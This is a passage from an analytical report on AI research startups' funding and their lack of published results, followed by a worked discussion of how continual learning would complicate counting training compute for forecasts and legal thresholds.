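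Investors have put billions of dollars into companies based on these ideas, but the companies have published very little.

| Company | Approach | Reported funding | Results published under its own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Joint-embedding world models | $1.03 billion | None by March 2026, and no product plans by September |
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL from experience | About $1 billion sought, $5 billion valuation | None known |
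| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $7 billion | None by late August 2026 |

AMI Labs raised its money before it had a product or a research result, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The closest thing to either is VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model for images and text that LeCun and some of his future colleagues published in December 2025. It reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which saves compute in inference rather than training. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warned in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. In September 2026, one of its vice-presidents said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies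 are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* covered the fundraising in early 2026, while the terms were still being negotiated. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) gives the later valuation. Both reports cover the company's plans and staff, not experiments.

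Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the most secretive. During an earlier funding round, he told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported in August that SSI had published no research in two years and that one of its investors expected its first model that month.

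Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* repeats a rumour that SSI's model updates its parameters while reading a document. One researcher claimed that he had tried an unnamed company's model and that it knew everything he had written in 15 years. A search tool with access to his documents could give the same impression. In late 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* still named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

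These companies are also buying the same hardware as everyone else. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable will get Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, and *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that SSI has access to the same platform. Their budgets are still small for frontier training. At Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million, AMI's entire funding round would pay for two runs of that size, and SSI's $7 billion would pay for about 14. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's and cost about $196 billion at the same cost per FLOP. Even with the more efficient chips expected by 2030, its share of the data centres' construction cost would be roughly $25 billion.

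### Counting compute when training never ends

A forecast of FLOP per training run assumes that training ends. Continual learning would move some training compute from one large run into everyday use of the model, and outsiders would probably count it as inference.

Consider a model with 1 trillion active parameters that a developer trains with 1e28 FLOP and then releases. It processes 10 trillion tokens a day for its users. Learning from all of them adds a full backward pass, at 4 FLOP per parameter per token:

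4 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion = 4e25 FLOP a day, or 1.5e28 a year

| What the count includes | Total after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Initial run only | 1.0e28 |
| Initial run and backward passes | 2.5e28 |
| Initial run, backward passes and the forward passes that also served users | 3.2e28 |

All three totals are defensible, and they differ by more than a factor of three. The third includes forward passes, as is usual when counting training compute, but the developer would have run them anyway. The second and third totals rise every day, so under either one the model could cross a legal compute threshold months after its release.

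The answer also depends on whether the updates reach a shared model. If each user has a private copy, a user who gives it 10 million tokens adds only 4e19 FLOP to that copy's training compute, which is negligible next to 1e28. The company would use just as much compute overall, but it would be spread across the copies. When agents learn from experience, simulators and software tests also use computing time that the usual formula for the network's FLOP leaves out.

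Forecasters could report the compute for the initial training run separately from the compute used for updates each year, and state whether the updates go into one model or many. Estimates of a company's chips and power would remain useful, because chips and power limit the total compute for training, updates and inference, however the company divides it.

Continual learning would also weaken the argument against training runs longer than about nine months. That argument assumes a developer can't release a model until training finishes. A model that learns in use would already be earning money, but its architecture would still become outdated. If training methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, a new run started after one year would need only a third of the old model's accumulated compute to match it. Developers might therefore keep starting large new runs even if their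 released models never stop learning.
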